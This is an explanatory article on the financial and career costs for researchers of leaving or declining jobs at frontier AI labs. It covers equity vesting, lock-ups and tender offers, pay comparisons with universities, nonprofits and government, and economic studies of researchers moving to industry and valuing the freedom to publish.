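# The career costs of leaving or staying out of frontier AI labs

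## What does it mean to leave a frontier AI lab or stay out of one?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They employ people for capabilities research, which aims to improve what AI systems can do, and for safety research, which aims to keep the systems from causing harm. They pay far more than a university, nonprofit or government department can, and much of the pay is in shares that employees come to own over several years. Someone who resigns early gives up some of those shares along with the salary, and someone who never joins gives up the chance of both. The career cost of leaving or declining a lab job also includes losses that are harder to value in money, such as access to very large computers and the later opportunities that come from having worked for a famous employer.

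These career costs also matter to people who never face the choice. Universities need AI researchers to train new ones, and governments need them to check what the companies claim about their products. Independent research, in which no AI company decides what is studied or published, needs people who can live on what it pays.

### A short history

In March 2013 Google bought a company that Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had founded the year before with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company had no product and no other staff, according to the Korean journalist 이 in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. Google was buying the people and the method they had used to win an image-recognition contest in 2012. Their system's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Offers had reached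 $44 million when Hinton ended the bidding and chose Google, but the final price remains secret.

Hinton stayed a professor, though. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) reports that only the two students moved outright, and that Hinton welcomed the deal as a way to keep the research in Toronto while helping Google apply it. He worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023, according to his University of Toronto page. Similar deals followed in 2014, when Google DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford startups, three of them professors who kept joint posts at the university, and in 2016, when Apple bought a startup with roots in a University of Washington project and made its founder, the professor Carlos Guestrin, head of machine learning at Apple. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, treats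 Hinton's sale as the beginning of a wider shift of AI research from universities to large technology firms, although by its figures 48% of AI researchers already worked in industry in 2001.

By 2025 the companies were hiring away each other's researchers. Meta offered senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, which responded with one-time bonuses for those who stayed, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. In June 2026 two of Google's best-known researchers announced that they were leaving, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. In November 2026 Anthropic, about five years old, listed its shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each, in an offering that Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* ranked ahead of SpaceX's listing that June.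 Anthropic's staff had previously been able to sell shares only on occasions that the company arranged, and the listing gave those shares a public price every trading day.

### Who leaves, who moves and who never joins

Talk of an AI "talent war" tends to run together four groups of people whose costs are quite different.

Lab staff who leave AI or go independent have the most to lose, because they give up future pay and unvested shares, and no new employer makes up the difference. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* names several others who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that autumn.

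Lab staff who move to a rival may forfeit shares too, but the rival can make up the loss, sometimes several times over. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, and within days she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* counts her as the fourth co-founder to leave that company within a year. Moves like hers show a good deal about what labs will pay, but almost nothing about whether a researcher could afford to leave the industry.

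People who decline lab jobs give up an offer rather than something they already had, so their loss is easy to overlook and very hard to measure. Employment statistics do not distinguish a new PhD who turned down a lab for a junior university post from one in the same kind of post who never had a lab offer.

People in universities, nonprofits or government whom the labs try to recruit give up money by staying, but they may lose the freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers if they join a lab. They are hard to distinguish from people who decline lab jobs, because a professor with a standing offer from a lab in effect declines it again every year. People also move between groups. Sutskever went from a Toronto research group to Google, then co-founded OpenAI, and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, whose chief executive Meta then hired away.

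### Two problems called retention

"Retention" is a personnel management term for keeping staff, and in discussions of AI it refers to two largely unrelated problems.

When labs worry about retention, they usually mean losing people to other labs. These moves stall projects, unsettle colleagues and, as Axios points out, leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit or keep the same small group of people. But the researchers who move still build frontier AI, so the number of people doing that work does not change.

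For universities and public regulators, poor retention means losing people to the labs as a whole, which leaves fewer people to teach, publish openly or examine the companies from outside. This is the problem that affects independent research. Labs can make it worse when they raise pay to keep staff from leaving for competitors, because this also widens the gap between lab pay and professors' salaries. Universities can let professors hold part-time company posts, as Toronto and Oxford did. This keeps them on the faculty but doesn't stop labs from poaching each other's staff.

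Evidence about people who switch labs does not easily apply to people who leave frontier labs altogether. A bonus that keeps someone from going to Meta may not keep someone who has come to think the work itself is a mistake. Even for people who switch labs, pay is only one motive. Researchers told Axios they also care about computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach.

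Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the company's concern about keeping employees who are committed to that purpose once their shares have made them extremely rich. The concern is reasonable, because a large grant gives employees a strong reason to stay until they receive the shares but can then pay for years of doing something else.

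### How a lab pays its researchers

A lab researcher's total compensation is the sum of salary, bonus and the value of shares granted, usually stated per year. Fortune reported base salaries above $400,000 at Anthropic. Bonuses can be yearly or one-off, like OpenAI's in 2025. Shares are granted mainly as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant, so its value is whatever the share is worth above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met.

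*Vesting* is the schedule by which granted shares or options become the employee's own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the clearest public example, the terms of Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao. Rao's hiring grant in 2024 was 14 million options at $1.30 each. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vests monthly over the following three. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million of the options had not vested. Anthropic's shares were then worth $17.66, so each option was worth $16.36 on paper, and Rao would have given up roughly $134 million by resigning that day.

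Researchers' grants differ in size, but the schedule is much the same. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units take four years of service to vest, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, and until November 2026 vesting also depended on the company's stock market listing. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to its filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. So more than four in five employees had joined within the previous 21 months and were less than halfway through a four-year schedule that began when they were hired.

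A *cliff* is the first vesting date, and an employee who leaves before it keeps none of their equity grant. The industry standard is 12 months. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The stated aim was to let new hires take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. The change also lets a researcher try the job for a few months and leave with some shares.

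Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Staff can even owe tax on shares before they can sell any, as Wilson (2026) describes in *AI liquidity*. Some companies therefore hold a *tender offer*, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares. In April 2026, Anthropic completed one for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or about $4.66 billion in total. Current and former employees could take part, though FrenchWeb's *IA : la liquidité des stock-options reconfigure la bataille des talents entre leaders* reported that sellers needed a minimum length of service. OpenAI has held at least eight such sales in five years. Staff who sell early can miss later gains, as those who sold Anthropic shares in April did when the shares listed at $83 in November.

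After a company lists its shares, insiders may not sell theirs during a period called the *lock-up*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that this is meant to keep them from dumping their stock on the market at once. Under Anthropic's staged lock-up, eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holding on the first trading day and may sell a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Beyond that, most will have to use trading plans in which they commit to the number of shares, the price and the date well in advance. The share price can change a lot in the meantime. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the stock opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30.

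In economics, the *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up for it. If a researcher turns down a lab salary of $400,000 for a university post at $150,000, the opportunity cost is the whole lab package, and the difference in salary alone is $250,000 a year. A *compensating differential* is pay that a worker gives up for something else they value in a job. A scientist who accepts $30,000 a year less to publish freely is paying a compensating differential of $30,000 a year.

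The pay gap between labs and universities only sets a bound on how much academics' freedom is worth to them. Suppose one professor would give up as much as $100,000 a year to be able to publish, and another would give up $300,000. If labs pay $50,000 more than the university, both stay. If labs pay $250,000 more, only the second stays, though the first also values the freedom to publish. The pay gap and a professor's choice show only whether the professor values that freedom at more or less than the gap, not by how much.

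### Where the evidence comes from

Administrative records are data that governments and companies collect for purposes such as taxes, social insurance or stock market regulation. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked US Census Bureau employment data to the publications of 42,000 AI researchers. Records like these show who changed employer, what happened to their pay and how much they published afterwards, without relying on anyone's memory or candour. They don't show which offers people refused or why anyone moved. They are also slow to arrive. This series ends in 2021, four years before Meta's hiring campaign. Stock market filings are far more current, but they mostly give totals. Anthropic's filing puts the paper value of all outstanding options at $98.2 billion as of June 2026, but as IBTimes UK notes, this doesn't show how many employees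 hold large fortunes.

Much of the available research on questions such as how mortgages or visas affect job changes is about scientists in other fields or workers in general. These studies can be better at separating cause from coincidence, because a large workforce sometimes provides a natural experiment, in which a rule changes for some workers but not others and researchers compare what the two groups do next. But the findings may not apply to AI researchers. For example, an employee with $3 million in unvested shares may not behave like one with $30,000.

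Personal accounts include interviews, resignation letters and essays like the one in *The Atlantic* in which David Robinson, who had written OpenAI's safety reports, explained the decision to leave. They are the most direct evidence on motives, and sometimes the only evidence on the terms of an exit. But they come from people willing to speak in public, who have every reason to describe their decisions in a way they are comfortable with. People who left quietly, or who thought about leaving and stayed, may have weighed things differently. Often there is no personal account at all. Colleagues and reporters commented at length when Jumper left Google DeepMind after nearly nine years, but Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind* reported that the reason was still unclear.

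## How much more do frontier labs pay?

The cash part of lab pay is fairly easy to find, because California requires employers to include a salary range in job adverts. OpenAI offers $250,000 to $445,000 for work on alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Its salary ranges for other research posts go as high as $555,000, and one starts at $380,000. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), an advert for an early-career cohort, lists a flat base salary of $295,000. All of these posts also come with shares.

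Anthropic's salaries are similar or higher. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) lists $350,000 to $500,000, and another of its safety posts offered $315,000 to $340,000. The highest range, $500,000 to $850,000, is for a job at Anthropic that suits people who have built training environments or large computing systems. These posts differ in seniority, so we can't tell from them whether labs pay safety researchers less than others. But a safety researcher can earn several hundred thousand dollars a year, excluding any shares.

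Google DeepMind and Meta advertise lower salaries. In 2025 their US adverts for research scientists typically gave base pay of roughly $170,000 to $250,000, plus a bonus and shares. The shares are publicly traded, so staff can sell them soon after they vest, and the lower salary doesn't necessarily mean a worse job.

### What the shares add

Job adverts don't include the size of share grants. The best evidence of their size is the cost companies record for paying staff in shares, which is available only as a total or an average.

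OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That is more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before it went public, and about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. OpenAI also paid some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars in 2025, according to CTech.

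According to its October 2026 filing, Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that this is $106,920 per person per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. About $1.1 billion of the total was the accounting cost of shares, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. The rest comes to about $460,000 per person per year in salary, benefits and other costs, which is consistent with the advertised pay.

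But the share figure is too low because it leaves out most of Anthropic's restricted stock units. The company recorded no expense for them before its listing, as NDTV Profit explains. Anthropic expected to record $8.2 billion for them on the day of the listing and another $24.1 billion over roughly the next two years. Divided among 5,300 people, the $24.1 billion alone is about $2.3 million per person per year, for grants the company had already made.

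These averages cover everyone from researchers to office staff, and a few very large grants pull them up. No company publishes the median grant for a researcher. A typical researcher's grant could be well below $1 million a year and still be worth more than their salary.

### Why headline packages mislead

The pay figures reported in the news are far larger. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had tried to hire some of his best people with signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though this is a competitor's account.

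The $250 million was for four years, or $62.5 million a year. That is still more than 40 times OpenAI's average share pay, and is almost no guide to what an ordinary researcher would give up by declining a lab job. Packages like this also pay out in full only to people who stay. According to Kabir, a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026 after one year. That figure was what Meta might have paid over the whole term, and the researcher may have received only a small part of it.

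The share price matters even more. Suppose Anthropic had granted a new employee $2 million in shares in April 2026, valued at the $25.91 that buyers paid in that month's tender offer. Those roughly 77,000 shares would have been worth $6.4 million at November's listing price of $83, so a reporter could accurately value the same package at either figure. Someone who joined after the listing with a $2 million grant would get about 24,000 shares at that price, and would need the company's value to rise again to do as well.

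This is also why the most quoted number about Anthropic's listing, an average of $44 million per employee, is a poor guide to pay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives the total as $232 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates the average by adding 1.77 billion shares under option to 1.03 billion restricted stock units, valuing them all at $83, and dividing by 5,300 employees. Subtracting the average of $2.91 a share that staff must pay to use their options lowers the result by only about $1 million per employee. The $44 million is misleading mainly because it combines several years of grants with an enormous rise in the share price, and includes shares that employees will lose if they leave too soon.

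The wealth behind that average is spread across most of the staff. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites estimates from Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, well over half held more than $10 million, and about 600 held more than $100 million. Date of joining seems to matter more than rank, so a junior researcher hired in 2023 may have far more than a senior one hired in 2026. These fortunes are mostly irrelevant to someone weighing an offer today, because new hires don't get shares at 2023 prices.

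### What universities, nonprofits and governments pay

An assistant professor of computing at a US research university earns roughly $110,000 to $140,000 for a nine-month year, according to surveys by the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments. Professors who win research grants can add up to three months of summer salary, bringing the total to around $150,000 to $190,000. Postdocs, researchers on short contracts after a PhD, earn much less. The US National Institutes of Health set its minimum for a new postdoc at $62,232 in 2025. That scale is for biomedical science, but many universities use it as a guide, and AI postdocs often earn somewhat more.

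Nonprofit salaries vary widely. METR, which tests what AI systems can do and whether they are dangerous, advertised research posts in 2025 at roughly $250,000 to $450,000, close to the salary OpenAI offers for alignment research. But METR is near the top of the nonprofit market, and many smaller groups pay less than $200,000.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, offered researchers £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025, or about $86,000 to $191,000. The upper figure was above ordinary civil service pay scales. The institute reached it by adding a "technical talent allowance", which made up more than half of the total at the most senior level.

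| Employer and group | Pay per year | Year | Source | Shares counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all staff, average | $1.5 million | 2025 | Fortune | Shares only |
| Anthropic, all staff, average cost | About $1.3 million | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | Kabir | Partly; most restricted stock units left out |
| OpenAI, early-career researcher | $295,000 | 2026 | OpenAI advert | No |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $250,000–$445,000 | Undated | OpenAI advert | No |
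| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | 2026 | Anthropic advert | No |
| Google DeepMind and Meta, US research scientist | Roughly $170,000–$250,000 | 2025 | Company adverts | No |
| METR, researcher | Roughly $250,000–$450,000 | 2025 | METR adverts | None to count |
| US assistant professor of computing | Roughly $110,000–$140,000 for nine months | Mid-2020s | Computing Research Association surveys | None to count |
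| US postdoc, first year | $62,232 | 2025 | National Institutes of Health scale | None to count |
| UK AI Security Institute, researcher | £65,000–£145,000 | 2025 | Institute adverts | None to count |

A lab researcher's salary might be twice a professor's and about the same as that of someone at METR. When shares are included, all of the non-lab jobs pay far less.

### One researcher over four years

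A hypothetical researcher in California is choosing between a lab and a nonprofit. The lab pays a $400,000 salary and grants $2 million in shares, which vest evenly over four years. That is $500,000 in shares a year, a third of OpenAI's 2025 average, on the assumption that most grants are smaller than the average. The nonprofit pays $200,000. The example also assumes that salaries and the share price stay constant, neither job pays bonuses, and the researcher sells the shares as they vest.

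Before tax, the lab job brings in $3.6 million over the four years and the nonprofit job $800,000, a difference of $2.8 million.

For a single person with no unusual deductions, federal, state and payroll taxes in 2026 take about 46% of the lab package and 34% of the nonprofit salary. The researcher would keep about $1.94 million from the lab and $530,000 from the nonprofit. The after-tax difference is about $1.4 million, which is half the pre-tax difference and equals nearly eleven years of take-home pay at the nonprofit.

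Most of the pay gap depends on the shares. If they became worthless straight away, the lab job would pay $1.6 million before tax and about $960,000 after it, and the researcher who chose the nonprofit would be about $430,000 worse off. If the share price doubled soon after the grant and stayed there, the gap after tax would be about $2.3 million. A researcher who turns down a lab therefore gives up a fairly certain $100,000 or so a year after tax, plus a good chance of gaining much more from the shares.

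The result also depends on which nonprofit is used for comparison. If the nonprofit pays $350,000, well within METR's range, the pay gap before tax falls from $2.8 million to $2.2 million, and nearly all of the remaining gap is shares.

### Could nonprofits and governments match the labs?

Some nonprofits already come close to frontier labs on salary, but nonprofits can't grant shares because they have no owners. To match the labs' pay, they would have to give researchers the equivalent in cash. For 50 researchers on the lab package above, this would cost $45 million a year, compared with $10 million at $200,000 each. A US nonprofit would also owe a 21% federal tax on any pay above $1 million per employee.

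The labs can spend on this scale because they have customers and investors. Anthropic's staff costs in the first nine months of 2026 were about 15% of its revenue, so it could raise pay a great deal if it had to, and a nonprofit could not outbid it.

Governments face tighter limits. In 2025, US law capped most federal civil service salaries at $195,200, less than the starting pay for OpenAI's early-career cohort. The British allowance shows that a government can work around its own pay scales, but ministers would have trouble defending a researcher's salary far above the prime minister's.

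But nonprofits don't need to match the whole package. Many researchers would accept less money for work they think is important or for the freedom to publish, as long as they can afford to. Someone might happily give up $500,000 a year in shares but be unable to raise a family in San Francisco on $150,000. A salary of $300,000 could change that person's decision, even though most of the gap would remain. Low pay also favours applicants with family money or no dependants, who aren't necessarily the best researchers.

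The main argument against higher pay is its cost. Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $200,000 and finds that it can recruit five more by offering $350,000. It would be hard to pay the newcomers so much more than their colleagues, so it raises everyone's salary to $350,000. The annual bill rises from $4 million to $8.75 million, and each additional researcher effectively costs $950,000 a year, more than the lab package. If the raise also keeps five of the original 20 from leaving for labs, it accounts for ten researchers, at $575,000 each. The case for higher pay depends heavily on how many people it attracts or keeps, which nobody has measured for AI safety nonprofits.

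A nonprofit that doubles its salaries may find it easier to hire from universities and government than from labs. It would gain good staff, but the number of people doing independent research would hardly change, and the public bodies that lost those staff would have even more trouble hiring.

Low pay discourages people who only want money from applying, so some people defend it as a test of commitment, but it also turns away committed people who can't afford the job. High-paying employers have to look for commitment in other ways. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would react if the company gave up its AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy. The question is a weaker test than a pay cut, since other candidates can presumably guess what the company would like to hear.

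The case for paying competitive salaries seems strong, at least for organisations that lose good candidates over money. The case for trying to replace the shares that lab employees receive is much weaker, and until recently no source of funds was large enough to attempt it.

That may be changing, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Fore estimates could be worth more than $100 billion. Paying 1,000 independent researchers $900,000 each would cost $900 million a year, less than 1% of that. But IBTimes UK points out that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not promised the money to AI research. A nonprofit that relied on this money would also depend on the share price of a company whose products it might need to criticise.

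## Does higher pay draw researchers out of universities?

At the start of this century, about 1.4% of AI researchers at US universities left for other employers each year. By 2021 the figure was 3.4%. Over the same two decades, the gap between top pay in industry and top pay in universities grew fivefold. Higher pay probably caused some of these departures, but it is hard to say how many, because the companies that offered more money also had far more computing power and data.

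### Two decades of pay records

These figures come from Akcigit and colleagues. To link publications to Census Bureau job records, they started with Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific papers that lists each author's name and institution. For each author, they searched for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution, and often found several. They then looked for the one who had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication. They found a match for 63% of the author entries.

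A researcher counted as working in AI if they published most often in machine learning, computer vision or one of five related fields. The earnings data come from reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. They include income from vested shares and exercised stock options, but not the value of unexercised options or any later gains on shares.

The study defines "academic" and "industry" broadly. A doctoral student who has published a paper and is on a university's payroll counts as an academic, so a student who graduates and goes to Google counts as leaving academia, just as a professor would. Industry includes every employer that isn't a university or college, so a professor who left for a hospital, or for a nonprofit like METR, would count as moving to industry.

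Pay at the 99th percentile in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%.

Very few researchers who leave a university can expect top-1% pay, though. Between 2011 and 2021, men working on AI earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned an average of $113,000 and $77,000. Leaving in those years typically meant a raise of tens of thousands of dollars a year, which is large relative to an academic salary but far less than $1.5 million.

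Since 2001, exits have grown about 2.4 times, while the pay gap at the top has grown fivefold. The gap in men's average pay roughly tripled between the 2000s and the 2010s, from $21,000 to $65,000, so exits kept up with average pay much better than with pay at the top. The yearly exit rate rose by 55% from about 2010, when it was 2.2%, but comparing that rise with the growth in the pay gap since 2001 would understate how much researchers seem to care about money.

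At a rate of 3.4% a year, 29 of every 100 researchers would have left after ten years, compared with 13 at the earlier rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave and nobody came back. Some do come back. About 70% of those who left were still in industry within five years.

In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left universities, compared with 1.1% of older ones. After 2017, the growth in young researchers' exits came from moves to large, established firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of moves to these firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%.

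Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as established in those years. Google turned 20 in 2018, which may explain part of the apparent shift. But if it did, moves to younger firms should have fallen, and they didn't.

### What happens after a move

People who change jobs voluntarily tend to get a raise wherever they go. To find out how much going to industry adds, Akcigit and colleagues ran an event study, comparing how pay changed after the move for researchers who left a university for industry and for those who went to another university.

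The study covers moves made between 2004 and 2018 and follows each person for several years before and after. It leaves out the year just before the move, when job-hunting might already have affected someone's work or pay, and uses the year before that as the baseline. It measures how far each person's earnings, papers and patents changed from the baseline, and compares the changes for people of the same age and field in the same year.

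Suppose pay rises by 50% for people who move to industry and by 20% for people who change universities. Moving to industry is then associated with a 25% gain in pay relative to changing universities, since 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

The study's results are in natural logarithms, so the percentage change is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient, minus one. Three years after the move, the coefficient for earnings is 0.49. Since *e* to the power of 0.49 is 1.63, the gain is 63%.

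| Outcome three years after the move | Coefficient | *e* to that power | Change relative to university movers | Industry movers' average before the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0.49 | 1.63 | +63% | About 37% below university movers |
| Papers per year | −1.04 | 0.35 | −65% | 2.09 |
| Patents per year | 1.84 | 6.30 | +530% | 0.06 |

The last column shows that people who went to industry had been earning much less than people who changed universities, so the 63% extra growth only brought them roughly level. For every $100,000 that a university mover earned, an industry mover began at about $63,000 and ended at about $103,000. The starting averages don't account for age, so the industry movers may simply have been more junior. The 63% doesn't mean that people in industry earned 63% more than similar people who stayed in universities.

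The growth in patents is also small in absolute terms, from an average of one patent every 17 years to one every two or three. The estimate is very imprecise because the study covers only about 2,000 moves of both kinds, and few of these researchers had any patents. The true increase could be anywhere from twofold to eighteenfold.

The evidence for a fall in publishing is stronger. The fall grows from 25% in the year of the move to 65% three years later, as we would expect if papers already under way kept appearing after the move. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern with different data in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, which followed computer scientists through their online career profiles. Five years after joining one of six big technology firms, researchers were publishing 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs, which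 can lead to a permanent post. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their other papers by 65%.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year go unwritten or unpublished as a result. They treat the number with caution because publications rose steeply just before researchers joined the big firms. If researchers were publishing more to get hired, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

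### Was it the money?

The event study can't show why anyone moved, because it starts with people who had already decided to go and measures what happened afterward. A researcher who joined Google only to use its computers would still have received the raise, and would look identical in the data to one who went for the money.

The evidence is also old. The earnings data end before ChatGPT's release, and the last moves in the event study were in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to grant. Researchers may respond differently to today's pay packages.

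Access to computing power is the most serious rival explanation. Top industry pay began rising sharply in the early 2010s, when researchers discovered that neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, improved greatly with more data and faster chips. Companies started buying both when they started raising pay. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computing power online.

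The pattern after 2017 fits this explanation quite well. That year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works better with more data and computing power. Young researchers then went in greater numbers to large, established firms, which had plenty of both, but not to smaller or younger firms, which could also offer shares. The large firms also had the most cash, so this is only weak evidence that pay was not the draw.

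Second jobs, however, provide slight evidence that AI researchers respond to better pay. The share of academic AI researchers with another job outside academia rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterward, and the share of their earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Among scientists in general, whose pay gap had grown far less, neither figure changed much. But a part-time job at a company can also come with access to its computers, so pay may not be the only reason AI researchers take one.

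A study of conference papers comes closer to showing cause and effect. Many academics submit papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes referees' scores even for papers it rejects. For papers with middling scores, acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two sets of reviewers judge some of the same papers in 2014, the second set rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

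Miserocchi and colleagues used this luck as a natural experiment. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. For those not already at one of the six big firms, acceptance raised the chance of joining one by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

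The most likely explanation is that companies noticed these authors and made them offers. A lucky acceptance shouldn't make someone care more about money or want to leave academia, and if anything it should make an academic career look more promising. The result is good evidence that demand from industry draws people out of universities, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the salary, shares, computers and colleagues that come with an offer.

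Acceptance made male students more likely to join the big firms, but it made female students more likely to get tenure-track jobs and no more likely to join the firms. This difference suggests that more than money is involved. Either the firms recruited women less actively or women weighed similar offers differently.

People who go into industry may also have wanted different things from the start. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry jobs cared more about both salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. The study was done before the AI boom and covered scientists in general. If the same is true in AI, many of the people most easily attracted by a lab's pay are also the most easily attracted by its computers, and it may not be clear which one persuaded them.

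A convincing test would need to compare AI posts where universities raised pay with similar posts where they didn't, with no change in computing power for either group. Publicly funded professorships could allow such a test, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Do companies take the best people?

In the *Nature* essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) report that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers are 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than certain older colleagues. The number comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki and three co-authors, who built a statistical model from nearly seven million papers.

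The ratio compares young researchers whose work is among the most cited with researchers ten years into their careers who have an average number of citations. The two groups differ in both age and reputation, so the ratio is far larger than either difference would produce alone. The ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. If the older researcher had a 0.05% chance of leaving in a given year, the younger one would have a 5% chance, and 95 out of 100 highly cited young researchers would still be at their universities a year later.

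Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones, which is probably a better guide to the effect of age. In their data, researchers who went to industry had published 2.09 papers a year before moving, compared with 3.39 for those who changed universities. This is some evidence against the idea that companies hire the most productive academics. But a few widely cited papers can matter more to an employer than a long list, and the companies may well have chosen people for that reason.

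Jurowetzki and co-authors also found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, found that citations rose after a move, but only temporarily. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but produced more AI papers in the most-cited tenth. Their highly cited work in other parts of computer science declined.

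These results can all be true at once. A researcher at a company might publish fewer papers on a narrower set of topics, but occasionally write one that is very widely read. People can still do novel research after leaving universities, as the company team that wrote the transformer paper did.

All of these studies cover only the work that companies allow researchers to publish, and companies seem to have changed what they allow. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) shows that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen from a peak between 2018 and 2021. If companies now keep their most valuable ideas to themselves, their published papers will look less original even if their research has improved. The public still loses in that case, because outsiders can't check the unpublished work or build on it.

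### What is the freedom to publish worth?

A classic 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern found evidence that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish. Many of the postdoctoral biologists he studied had several job offers at once, and among the offers to the same person, those that gave more scientific freedom tended to pay less.

Measuring how much pay scientists give up to publish requires comparing job offers made to the same person. Imagine that a star biologist has offers of $120,000 with the right to publish and $140,000 without it, while an average biologist has offers of $80,000 and $95,000. Each would earn less in the job that allows publishing. But if the star takes the first job and the average biologist takes the second, the one who publishes will earn $25,000 more in a salary survey. Stern's result disappeared when the analysis didn't compare each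 person's own offers.

But preferences can vary widely around an average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

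For *The Price of Silence*, an early version of the project, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in company research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a scientist's answers is their price for giving up publishing. Some respondents seemed to find publishing a burden. A company that wants secrecy can hire them without paying extra, but it may miss out on talent, because the more able scientists tended to want more money to give up publishing.

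Survey respondents may behave differently when they get a real job offer, and none of this evidence is specifically about AI researchers. But it does suggest that the freedom to publish will keep some people in universities but not others.

Researchers' reasons for publishing also matter. Sauermann and Roach note that scientists who accept low pay because publications help their careers may later ask for more money or leave. The ICLR experiment suggests this is plausible in AI, where an accepted paper improves a student's chances of a job at a big firm. Some young academics who seem to be giving up money for freedom may be building the publication record that will get them into a lab.

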